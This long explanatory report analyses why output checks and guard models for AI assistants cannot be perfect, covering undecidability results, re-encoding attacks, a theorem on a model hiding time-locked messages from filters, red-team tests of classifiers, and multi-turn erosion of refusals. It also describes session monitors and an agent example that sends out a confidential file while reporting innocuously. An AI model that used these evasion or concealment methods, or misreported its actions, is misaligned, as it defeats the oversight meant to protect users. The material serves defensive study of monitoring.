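A response might contain a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and deletes a database if it reaches one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since the 18th century that no such number exists, but they haven't proved it. A check that always correctly determined whether such programs would delete the database would have to settle the question.

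Somebody may solve this hard case, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If we take any program that leaves the database alone and add a last line that deletes the database, the new program deletes it exactly when the old one finishes. A perfect check for deletion would therefore solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable.

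Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what a program does, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply the theorem to output checks. Their argument has four premises:

1. The policy judges a program by what it does when it runs, not by how its text looks.
2. Some programs break the policy and others don't.
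3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm sorts all programs correctly by such a property.
4. An output check is an algorithm, even when it is a language model.

It follows that no output check enforces the policy without error. Rice's theorem concerns the results a program returns, but a program can do damage without returning anything, so Amer and colleagues prove a version for the actions a program performs. Their version also covers guards that read the prompt. Adding randomness doesn't help, because for any undecidable policy, a randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

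### Which policies an algorithm can decide

A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text and always finish with the correct verdict. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard (one that gives the correct verdict on everything the model can write) exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is decidable, the deciding algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard for such a model gives the correct verdict on every text, so it is itself a deciding algorithm.

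If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get an exact guard, which is impossible.

| A policy that forbids a response if it… | Decidable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| contains a phrase from a fixed list | yes | the software scans the text once |
| isn't valid JSON | yes | a parser reaches the end and has an answer |
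| is a program that deletes the database within a million steps | yes | the software can run it for a million steps in a test environment |
| is a program that ever deletes the database | no | the check would solve Turing's problem |
| is a false statement of arithmetic | no | this follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| would lead a perfect follower of instructions to do harm | no | the instructions can describe any program |

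The last row applies only to an idealised reader who follows every instruction exactly and never runs out of time or memory. Amer and colleagues state that it isn't a theorem about persuading people.

A parser can determine whether a response is valid JSON by reading to the end of the text, and nothing that happens later can change the result. The rule "contains no malware" can't be checked this way, because whether a program is malware depends on what it does when it runs. Running it in a test environment will eventually reveal any harmful action it takes on that input, but an hour without one doesn't rule out a harmful action later.

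Deployers often replace the undecidable rule with a decidable one, such as rejecting any program that contains a fragment of known malware or that does something harmful during a ten-minute test run. A check can enforce either rule exactly and still miss malware that contains no known fragment or stays inactive during the test. The errors then come from the difference between the rule and what the deployer wanted to prevent.

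### Blocking whatever the check can't clear

The best reply to the undecidability argument is that a check doesn't have to classify every program correctly. It can pass only the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. Such a check never passes a forbidden program, though it may block harmless ones. Software engineers already use tools of this kind, which analyse an approximation of a program and raise an alarm whenever they can't rule out a fault.

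How much useful output a cautious check blocks depends on what people ask for. If the shop's developers mostly want short scripts to add up columns of numbers, the check could allow only programs without open-ended loops or file access, and few people would notice. A security company would lose much more. A program that repairs a vulnerable server needs extensive access to it, so the check may block the repair along with the attack. Amer and colleagues point out that blocking permitted outputs can itself be dangerous, because people may need them to recognise or fix a threat.

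A second reply is that real models have a length limit, so they have a finite number of possible responses. A giant table could list the right verdict for each one, which means an exact guard exists in principle. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't technically apply to computers with limited memory either. But the table is useless in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and someone would still have to work out the verdicts. Amer and colleagues add that no single algorithm can produce an exact guard for every length limit it is given. Their proof doesn't rule out a practical guard for a particular limit.

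The deployer can also apply the check to actions rather than text. A monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can block all attempts to delete the database without stopping any program that doesn't try to. It doesn't have to predict deletions, because it acts only when the program attempts one. The shop can use such a monitor for refunds and databases, but not for a response that a person reads. There, delivering the text is the harmful act, so the monitor has to judge the text before it is delivered, like any output check.

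### A text that means more to its recipient

A second argument from Glukhov and colleagues also covers the many harmful responses that contain no program, and it holds for responses of limited length. It starts from the fact that the meaning of a text depends partly on what its reader knows. For example, a baker needs to know a customer's usual order to understand a note that reads "the usual, please."

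The argument has three premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, so is any re-encoding of it that the recipient can turn back into the original.
2. The model can re-encode its answer in whatever way the user specifies.
3. The check doesn't know which re-encodings the recipient can reverse.

Suppose a policy permits text A and forbids text B. Some re-encoding turns B into A, and the recipient may know how to reverse it. Then A can convey B, so by the first premise the policy should forbid A as well. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so a policy that satisfies the premises must forbid everything or permit everything.

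The proof covers more cases than are dangerous in practice, because it allows any re-encoding, including one that turns "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" into a complete chemical procedure. A five-word sentence can't contain that procedure, so a recipient would need to have it already to reverse the encoding. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually don't know the answer in advance and need a re-encoding that works on any text. The serious cases are therefore responses that contain the information in a form the recipient can decode but the check can't.

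The second premise isn't fully true of current models. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that disguised its output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so the lower figure is only a little better than guessing. The answer an attacker gets past the check may therefore be wrong. But the large gap between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less, and tools that run code make it easier for a model to re-encode its answer exactly.

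A deployer can also limit how much information a response can convey. Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the model can return only texts from a list approved in advance. If the shop assistant had to choose from 20 prepared replies, each response could carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information, however someone interpreted it. That is enough to tell Ben that his parcel is late but far too little to convey a dangerous procedure. This restriction would also make the assistant much less helpful.

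### Reading the input as well

The third premise fails if the check has the same information as the recipient. When a user tells the model how to write its answer, those instructions are in the conversation, so a check that reads the conversation can use them to interpret the response. This is the main argument for an exchange classifier. The classifier can't recover what the recipient learned elsewhere, but it may not need to, because it can flag an exchange solely because the input contains a request for an answer in a form it can't read.

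Cunningham and colleagues compared an exchange classifier with Anthropic's older design of separate input and output classifiers, with both set to the same refusal rate on WildChat. Paid attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

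| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Serious failures per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Model behind the classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the older design, but 15 failures in total are too few to show a reliable difference. If the two systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. Even that calculation assumes independent queries, but one attacker may send thousands of similar ones.

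The systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The exchange classifier also judged outputs with a larger model than the old output classifier did, which may matter more. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the larger model rather than from reading the input.

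Later results fit the lower rate. The first of Anthropic's two cascades, which also read inputs and outputs together, had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, and the second had an even lower rate. These figures don't isolate the effect of context either, because Anthropic had also changed other parts of the design and, for the first test, the questions and rewards. Experts outside the reward programme also found attacks on the first cascade that worked across the whole set of questions, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. A count from paid testers therefore doesn't show the most a determined attacker could achieve.

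Letting the guard read the prompt is still sensible for a deployer who expects hostile users, as long as the guard uses the prompt to interpret the response. HaloGuard's base version largely labelled the prompt instead.

### Harm that no efficient filter can detect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) makes a third argument, which applies even to exchange classifiers because the filter it considers reads both the prompt and the response. The recipient needs only more computing time than the filter, not a secret that the filter lacks.

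Ball and colleagues start from cases where harm is hard to judge, since filters for obvious harm are easy to build. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. The harm may become clear only after the company has followed the plan.

In their formal setting, a measure H gives each response z a score H(z), where zero means harmless and larger numbers mean more harm. The measure stands for what happens when someone uses the response in the world. The filter has the following powers and limits:

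- It sees the prompt and the response.
- It may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless responses, or from an approximate description of H.
- It may use more computing time than the model, but not enough to break the cryptography.
- It can't ask H for the score of a new response.
- It works from outside the model, without access to its weights.

The theorem is that for every model M whose responses are varied enough, there exist another model M′, about as fast, and a harmfulness measure H′ with the following property. The responses of M′ are harmful according to H′, but no filter of this kind can distinguish them from the responses of M. H′ almost always rates M's own responses the same way as the original measure, so it doesn't just rate everything as harmful.

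In the proof, M′ hides a locked message in word choices that look random, and H′ has enough time to unlock it. Blocking uncertain cases doesn't solve this, because a filter can't tell M′'s harmful responses from M's harmless ones and so blocks nearly the same share of both. If it blocks 2% of the harmless responses, it blocks only about 2% of the harmful ones.

#### The cryptographic assumption

The lock is a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but takes a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The version in the proof asks for

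r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The number n is the product of two large primes.

A small example is r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. The ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, divide the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, and use the remainder, 4, as the new exponent, which gives 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, as far as anyone knows, nobody else can find the factors in a reasonable time, so they have to do the squarings one after another.

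Cryptographers haven't proved that the squarings can't be sped up, but decades of experience support the assumption. A large quantum computer would break this version. Newer puzzles are based on problems that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their construction works with any time-lock puzzle.

#### How far deployed systems meet the conditions

Current output checks meet several of the theorem's conditions. A guard model usually receives the text but not the weights of the model that wrote it, is trained on labelled examples, and can't observe the long-term effects of a response. Its computing power is far below the theorem's limit.

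The model is the weakest part of the comparison. The theorem establishes that a suitable M′ exists, and the proof builds one for the purpose. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT course taught by a member of the team behind the theorem, explains that the team's related theorem on input filters doesn't show that an existing, honestly trained model is open to attack. The output theorem has the same structure. It is a reason to worry about a model that someone has tampered with or that has learned to deceive, but it gives no failure rate for the shop's assistant.

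The construction also defines the harmfulness measure. The hidden message matters only if someone or something unlocks it after the response passes the filter. Ben only reads his messages, so a filter has enough computing budget to process anything he can understand in a minute. A company that runs a generated program for months is closer to the theorem's setting, because the program's later behaviour may depend on computations the filter had no time to do.

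Short responses don't have enough room to hide a puzzle either. In RSA cryptography, n is commonly 2,048 bits long, and a response needs at least that many bits of randomness to hide a puzzle that size. The message to Ben has fewer than 20 words, so even at a generous ten bits a word, it could hide less than a tenth of the puzzle. A long report or a large program has much more room.

Some deployed checks, such as Anthropic's probe, fall outside the setting because they use the model's internals. The theorem doesn't rule out detecting M′ this way, but it doesn't show that a probe would succeed. The conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), recommends giving auditors access to models' weights, which follows naturally from the result. It also concludes that companies must devote at least as much computing power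 to safety as to capability. That advice fits the theorem on input filters, which concerns filters weaker than the model. In the output setting, matching the model's resources wouldn't be enough, because a filter can use more computing power than the model and still fail.

The conference version adds tests of two small guard models on 1,097 prompts designed to make models misbehave. When a prompt passed the input check, the response also passed Llama Guard 2's output check 59% to 67% of the time, and ShieldGemma's 83% to 90% of the time. Ball and colleagues present this as evidence that their theory matters in practice. But the responses contained no time-lock puzzles, and the rates count harmless responses as well as harmful ones. The tests are a reason to distrust these two guards on hostile prompts, but a better guard could improve on the figures without contradicting the theorem.

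### Worst cases and measured rates

Together, these results rule out a guarantee that an output check will be right in every case for every policy. They don't set a minimum for how often a check will fail in use. Amer and colleagues prove that a check can have a very low average error even when the policy is undecidable. For any fixed pattern of traffic, some finite list of texts covers, say, more than 99.9% of what the model writes. A guard could pass the permitted texts on that list and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text, and it would wrongly block fewer than one response in 1,000, because the model hardly ever writes the infinitely many permitted texts that are not on the list.

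This guard exists in theory, but building it would require finding out which texts on the list are permitted, and no algorithm can do that for every possible list. The example shows that infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability, so a measured false positive rate of 0.05% doesn't conflict with the theorems.

The average stops being reassuring when an attacker chooses the requests, because the attacker will look for the rare failures. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit:

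expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that such a use gets a forbidden response past the check, and λ is the minimum harm such a response does. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs at least a million euros, the expected loss is at least 10 cents per use, or 100,000 euros over a million uses. The check's accuracy on ordinary customers doesn't lower that figure.

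Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that requirements about meaning or effects state a tolerated error rate, the kind of traffic it applies to, and the attacker it assumes. A supplier can test a promise to miss no more than one malicious program in 1,000 on an agreed sample, but cannot confirm by testing a promise never to produce malware. The shop can still demand exactness where the rule allows it. For example, its software can guarantee that every response it accepts is valid JSON and that `refund_eur` is never above 50.

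## Acceptable responses in a session that has gone wrong

The shop's software can guarantee that no single refund exceeds 50 euros. But Ben has received four refunds of 40 euros in one conversation, for a total of 160 euros. If the shop meant its limit to cover the whole conversation, the assistant has broken it, even though each refund was under 50 euros.

Mishra and colleagues call this conversational risk accumulation. They treat a session as a series of turns, each consisting of a user's message and the response, and set three conditions:

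1. The session as a whole violates a policy.
2. Every turn, judged alone, scores below a threshold τ.
3. A score that also uses the earlier turns reaches its own threshold θ.

In symbols,

y(S) = 1, max g(tᵢ) < τ, max G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

where y(S) is 1 if session S violates the policy, g scores a turn alone, and G scores it in the light of the turns before it.

For the shop, g can be 1 if a refund exceeds 50 euros and 0 otherwise, and G can be 1 if the total refunded so far exceeds 50 euros and 0 otherwise. Both thresholds can be 0.5.

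| Refund | Amount | Score alone (g) | Total so far | Score with history (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 | 0 | €40 | 0 |
| 2 | €40 | 0 | €80 | 1 |
| 3 | €40 | 0 | €120 | 1 |
| 4 | €40 | 0 | €160 | 1 |

The session meets all three conditions. G reaches its threshold at the second refund, so software that added up the refunds before each payment would have stopped Ben at 40 euros without a guard model.

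The policy determines whether there is a violation. If four items arrived broken and the limit applies to each item, the same four refunds are fine.

The third condition is weak on its own, because a score of 1 for every turn of every session would satisfy it. A useful score must also stay low in acceptable sessions. The second condition depends on the quality of g, the check on single turns. If g is poor, even openly harmful sessions fit the definition.

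### Four ways for a session to go wrong

Research on long conversations often runs together four problems that call for different safeguards:

- A later response is itself harmful. A user keeps asking until the assistant gives in and writes the forbidden instructions. An output check can catch this, because the instructions are in the response.
- Harmless pieces add up. A user collects a stranger's employer, gym and working hours in separate answers. No single answer contains the profile.
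- The session drifts away from its task. A student asks a tutoring assistant for a hint, then for the next step, then for the one after that, until the assistant has done the homework.
- The actions are harmful but the text is innocuous. An agent sends a confidential file to an outside address and reports, "The summary is ready."

A check that judges one response at a time can't be expected to find the last three, however accurate it is.

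Mishra and colleagues list five types of accumulated risk, which do not correspond one-to-one with the four problems. Two involve pieces that are harmless on their own, and one is drift. In the fourth, a user wears down the assistant's refusals, and in the fifth, a user plants misleading instructions early in the conversation. Either of these last two can end in a response that breaks the policy on its own. If the output check flags that response, the session no longer fits the formal definition.

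### When the assistant gives in

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how three open models respond to a user who persists after being refused. A second copy of each model played the user and pursued one of two harmful goals: getting medical advice that should come from a professional or getting information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4 labelled every response as safe or unsafe.

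In short conversations, the researchers generated two candidates for every message on both sides and followed every branch up to the assistant's sixth response, which produced 2,048 paths per run. The number of paths doubles with each message, so for longer conversations they sampled single paths, up to the assistant's 51st response. The table shows the share of responses that the guard labelled safe.

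| Model and topic | 1st response | 6th response | 51st response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early, so a test with six exchanges would reveal much of the problem. A test that stops after one message would miss most of it.

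The simulated user's messages didn't become more openly harmful over time. In one set of conversations, the guard labelled more of the user's messages safe as the assistant's responses got worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the assistant's earlier concessions, which stay in the conversation, make further ones more likely. They point out that a harmless-looking follow-up can still pursue the harmful goal, so the pattern doesn't prove this explanation.

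The exact percentages depend on one guard model, Llama Guard 4, which is among the weaker guards on response benchmarks. It is more likely to label a safe response unsafe when the prompt is unsafe. If a hostile conversation has a similar effect, some of the decline comes from labeling errors. The study also used only two harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Salmani and Lewis conclude that safeguards may need to work at the level of the conversation. Their results support this less directly than they seem to, because a guard model identified the unsafe responses one by one. A deployer running the same guard as an output check could have withheld them.

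The better argument for session-level protection is that a persistent user gives the check many chances to fail, just as automatic retries do. With HaloGuard 2.0's miss rate and independent errors, at least one of ten unsafe responses would get through 89% of the time. Ending the session at the first flag cuts this to 19.5%, because an unsafe response then gets through only if the check misses the first one. A deployer can do this by counting flags, although ending a session after one flag would be harsh on users who trigger a false alarm.

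### Scoring what accumulates

Harm made up of harmless pieces is harder to detect because there may be no flags to count. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for picture stories in which every panel looks ordinary but the sequence conveys a hateful message. In one story, three cartoon panels of a newsreader talking about a cat together express a racist stereotype about Chinese people.

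Five commercial image models made 4,717 complete sets of panels. Human reviewers judged that more than 80% of each model's sets conveyed the intended message, including 99% of those from the most capable model. The best dedicated safety model caught 34.9% of the sets, and Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4%.

A monitor that read all the user's prompts so far did much better. It caught 97.3% of the hateful stories and wrongly flagged 1.82% of the harmless ones, which were closely matched to the hateful ones. Methods that examined only the full set of finished panels caught at most 80.2%. The story is apparently easier to recognize from the user's instructions than from the pictures. These results come from stories of two to five panels, so they may not carry over to a conversation with a hundred turns.

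For text, Mishra and colleagues propose three signals that software can update after each turn:

- drift, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the user's opening request and a summary of the conversation so far
- accumulation, which measures how much the assistant has disclosed about each person, organisation or place
- compliance, which rises when the assistant refuses less often than it did a few turns earlier

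The accumulation score grows slowly at first and then quickly. For each person, the software keeps a list of possible attributes, such as name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details, and weights them by sensitivity. It multiplies the weighted share disclosed by the square of the plain share. If all six attributes have equal weight, the score after n of them is

(n / 6)³

One attribute gives 0.005, three give 0.125, five give 0.58, and a complete profile gives 1. The steep rise reflects the idea that revealing a fifth fact about a stranger is more dangerous than revealing the first.

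The software then scales the signals to between 0 and 1 and combines them:

session score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance

This is easy to understand, but it hardly works. Mishra and colleagues tested it on artificial eight-turn conversations, in which every type of harmful session had harmless counterparts on similar topics. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.598, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0.

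The software did worst on sessions that assembled a profile of a private person, with an AUROC of 0.159. The harmless counterparts were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more names and places that the software recognised. It counted the disclosures correctly enough, but it didn't account for biographical details about historical figures being acceptable to share.

CRA-Net, a small neural network that reads the signals turn by turn, scored 0.993. When a language model reworded the templates behind the conversations, the score fell to 0.829, so the network had partly learned the original phrasing. A version trained to ignore differences between types of harm scored 0.919 both before and after the rewording.

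CRA-Net also had trouble with types of harm that were missing from its training data. When it was trained on the original conversations without any profile-building sessions, it had an AUROC of 0.000 on those sessions, ranking every harmless session above every harmful one. More varied training data helped, but results on unfamiliar types often stayed below 0.5. A deployer who buys a session monitor should ask which kinds of accumulation its developer trained it on.

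### Whether the full transcript is enough

An obvious alternative is to show an ordinary guard model the whole conversation. Mishra and colleagues tried this with small versions of two guards that they had not trained on their data. The results looked excellent on artificial sessions, but one guard did much worse on attacks that people had written.

| Guard | AUROC, artificial sessions | AUROC, human-written attacks |
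|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net, version trained to ignore types of harm | – | 0.929 |

Llama Guard 3's drop is enough to reject the general claim that a guard with the full transcript can recognise a bad session. Qwen3Guard's result suggests that some guards can, but there are three reasons to be cautious about it.

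Some of the artificial sessions aren't examples of accumulated risk, because a guard can flag them by recognising a single request. In one type, the user sets up a fictional character and then asks for harmful content in that role. In another, a harmful request sits among long harmless messages. Mishra and colleagues didn't run the same guards on single turns, so the near-perfect scores don't show how much the history helped.

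The human-written test has a different weakness. Its 750 attacks come from CoSafe, a collection of conversations for testing safety, and its 222 harmless sessions are ordinary chats from ShareGPT. The two groups differ in topic and style as well as in intent, which makes them easier to tell apart.

The published figures for Qwen3Guard contradict each other. At a threshold that catches 90% of the attacks, it reportedly flags every harmless session, yet its reported AUROC is 0.997. If it did flag every harmless session at that threshold, the attacks it missed would score below all of them, and its AUROC could be at most 0.90. At least one of the figures must be wrong, and Mishra and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

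A high AUROC isn't enough to choose a threshold either. The standard CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.919 on the human-written attacks, so it ranked most attacks above most harmless chats, but it caught only 20.7% of the attacks with a threshold chosen on artificial data. A deployer needs labelled sessions from its own product to choose a better threshold.

#### A test that counting could pass

Results on a session benchmark such as CoSafe can easily mislead. In the version that Mishra and colleagues used, all 750 conversations with gradual escalation have three user turns, and all 1,050 in the comparison group have one. Software that only counted turns would therefore have an AUROC of 1.0. Many of the one-turn conversations are also direct attacks, so a low flag rate on them doesn't show that ordinary users would rarely be flagged.

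The simple combined score reached 0.9999 on this dataset. It fell to 0.083 when Mishra and colleagues compared the same attacks with harmless chats that also had three turns. Ordinary people change the subject more than attackers do, so the drift signal rated them riskier. At the threshold chosen on CoSafe, the score flagged all 120 harmless chats in another sample.

This is why the artificial sessions all have eight turns and the human-written test uses only three-turn conversations. Anyone reading a claim about session monitoring should check whether the good and bad sessions have the same length before looking at the score.

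### Remembering what an agent has done

If the harm is in an agent's actions, the monitor needs access to the tool calls, and a longer transcript of the agent's messages may not help. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that examines an agent's plan before any tool runs. The plan lists each step's tool, inputs, required permissions and cost, whether the step touches sensitive data, and whether it can be undone. The monitor can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or send it back for revision.

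At first the monitor judged each plan separately. To cover longer sessions, Hossain and colleagues added four kinds of memory:

- the sensitive items the agent has already accessed
- all the permissions it has used
- the number of unsafe attempts so far
- the total cost

The test of the monitor used 95 unsafe sessions and 25 legitimate ones. In some of the unsafe sessions, the agent reads sensitive data in an early step and sends it out in a later one. In others, it gains permissions bit by bit or keeps retrying something unsafe. The monitor caught none of the 95 critical turns without memory, but with memory it caught them all and raised no false alarms.

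The result shows that missing information can be the whole problem, since the rules gained only a record of earlier turns. It is weaker evidence of accuracy in real use. Hossain and colleagues wrote the sessions themselves, and the four types of unsafe session closely match the kinds of memory. The test produced no false alarms in 25 legitimate sessions, but a sample that small is also consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 14%. They haven't yet tested the memory on sessions from real agents.

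Another of their tests shows a limit of this approach. It used AgentHarm, a public benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that often use the same tools. The monitor was given the tools used but not the user's request, and its F1 was only 0.591. The same list of tool calls could send a newsletter or a fraudulent email to 300 people.

The shop's case is easier because a record of total cost would stop Ben's second refund, whatever the assistant writes to him, if the limit covers the whole conversation. The monitor typically takes about 0.2 milliseconds per plan on an ordinary processor, so speed isn't an obstacle.

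### Stepping in before the response

A session monitor can also try to redirect a conversation. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces one called TrajSafe, which reads the conversation and the user's latest message before the assistant responds. It usually does nothing, but sometimes it adds an instruction for the assistant, such as to ask what the user wants the information for, leave out certain details, suggest a safer goal, or refuse.

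They trained the monitor on simulated conversations with a reward that has two equal parts:

reward = ½ × (1 − harm) + ½ × restraint

The harm score is another model's rating of the conversation. The restraint score depends on whether the simulated user has a harmful goal. If the user has no harmful goal, restraint is 1 when the monitor never intervenes, and otherwise 0.3 times the share of turns in which it didn't intervene. If the user has a harmful goal, restraint is 0 when the monitor never intervenes, 1 when it intervenes once or twice, and 0.3 lower for each further intervention.

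Suppose the monitor interrupts one turn of a harmless four-turn conversation. Restraint is 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225, so even with no harm the reward is 0.61 instead of 1. This discourages needless interruptions, while the rule for harmful goals stops the monitor from learning to do nothing.

The test used 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios, with a language model simulating the user. When Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B each harmful goal in a single request, 9.9% of its answers were harmful. When the simulated user spread the goal over several turns, 86.4% of conversations produced a harmful response. The table shows the effects of different safeguards on that model.

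| Safeguard | Harmful scenarios with a harmful response | Harmless scenarios with a needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% |
| Llama Guard 4, reading prompts and responses | 51.5% | 31.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, reading prompts | 29.6% | 55.5% |
| TrajSafe | 9.9% | 11.6% |

Across the 146 harmless scenarios, TrajSafe raised the number of needless refusals by only four with Llama-3.1-8B, one with Qwen3-4B and four with GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5-mini, which was safer to begin with, harmful outcomes fell from 14.4% to 0.8% and needless refusals rose from 12.3% to 15.1%. Whether the drop in harmful outcomes justifies the extra refusals depends on the product. The harmless scenarios were chosen because they sound sensitive, so the shop's customers would probably see fewer extra refusals.

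The guard models had the full conversation and still left a great deal of harm, which is more evidence that access to the transcript isn't enough to prevent it. But the comparison puts the guards at a disadvantage, because when one flagged something, the software only added a warning to the assistant's instructions, which the assistant could ignore. A deployer would normally let the guard withhold the response, which should stop more harm.

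Guo and colleagues also counted a conversation as harmful when another guard model, WildGuard, classified a response in it as harmful. Their test therefore mostly measures whether an assistant complies with harmful requests, which an output check can also detect. It doesn't show that TrajSafe would detect a profile forming from answers that WildGuard classifies as safe.

### What OpenAI has reported from practice

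In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In its example, an assistant correctly points a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. That answer is harmful by itself, so an output check could still catch it.

The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. That November, OpenAI denied in its reply that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safety measures.

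If the allegation about the flags is correct, the system recognised individual messages as dangerous, and the main failure was that nothing turned the growing number of flags into a decision about the person. A more accurate classifier would have raised more flags without changing what happened next. The complaint is one side's account, though, and the number of flags doesn't show what an intervention would have achieved.

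OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, gave users more visibility and control, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

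OpenAI explains that a monitor has to check what outcome a sequence of actions is leading toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. Hossain and colleagues made the same change by giving their monitor a memory. Because OpenAI introduced several measures together, any improvement afterwards can't be credited to the monitoring alone.

### The case against watching whole sessions

#### Privacy

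A session monitor has to keep information from earlier in the session, whereas a check on a single response can discard the text after reaching a verdict. The accumulation score of Mishra and colleagues requires keeping a great deal. To detect that a user is assembling a profile of a stranger, the software builds the same profile itself, storing the stranger's employer, location and schedule in one place. Anyone who broke into the monitor could take the completed profile.

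Deployers can reduce this risk by storing less. The shop needs only a running total to enforce its refund limit, and a count of flags doesn't require the flagged text. Mishra and colleagues suggest keeping only the riskiest entries and letting old ones fade, mainly to save memory, but this would also leave less to steal. However, the monitor may then miss a user who returns to the same person 40 turns later.

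If the deployer sends every transcript to an outside company's model, it would also share any health or financial details in the transcript again with every check, even when they are irrelevant to the latest response.

#### False alarms

As with single responses, most flags can be wrong because real violations are rare. If one session in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor has the error rates that Leng and colleagues measured for picture stories, only about one flag in 20 is correct, and the rest fall on users who have done nothing wrong.

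The thresholds can also be fragile. Mishra and colleagues set one version of CRA-Net's threshold at 0.476, which caught 90% of harmful sessions in their validation data but flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats. At 0.492, it flagged none of those chats and caught every harmful session in the test set. They recommend the second threshold as ready for deployment. But they chose it on the same 1,000 chats, and lowering it by only 0.016 causes all of them to be flagged. Scores could easily shift by that much with slightly different customers.

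Wrongly flagging a session also tends to do more harm than wrongly flagging a response. A customer who loses an answer can ask again, but a customer whose session ends may lose an hour's work and start to feel watched. This is a good reason to begin with the milder measures Mishra and colleagues suggest, such as a warning or added friction, and to end the session only if the risk persists.

#### Several sessions or accounts

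A session monitor also keeps no data after the session ends. If Ben asks for one refund today and another next week, the total in each session is 40 euros. The shop can fix this by keeping the total on the customer's account or the order, but it can't as easily connect two accounts, or two people who share what they have learned. Guo and colleagues tested only single sessions and list harm that continues across sessions as an open problem.

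Linking accounts requires more data, such as payment details, addresses or devices, and it introduces new mistakes. For example, two flatmates with the same address may both have received broken parcels. The shop already needs payment records to prevent fraud, so keeping refund totals with them is reasonable. It would be much harder to justify combining everything that people at one address have ever asked a chatbot.

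### One bad response in a good session

A session monitor doesn't replace the output check either, because a response can leak personal data in an otherwise normal session. Suppose Ben asks for a 40-euro refund for a broken mug. He stays on the subject, the assistant has no reason to refuse anything, and it issues only that refund. But it copies Anna's email address into the confirmation message.

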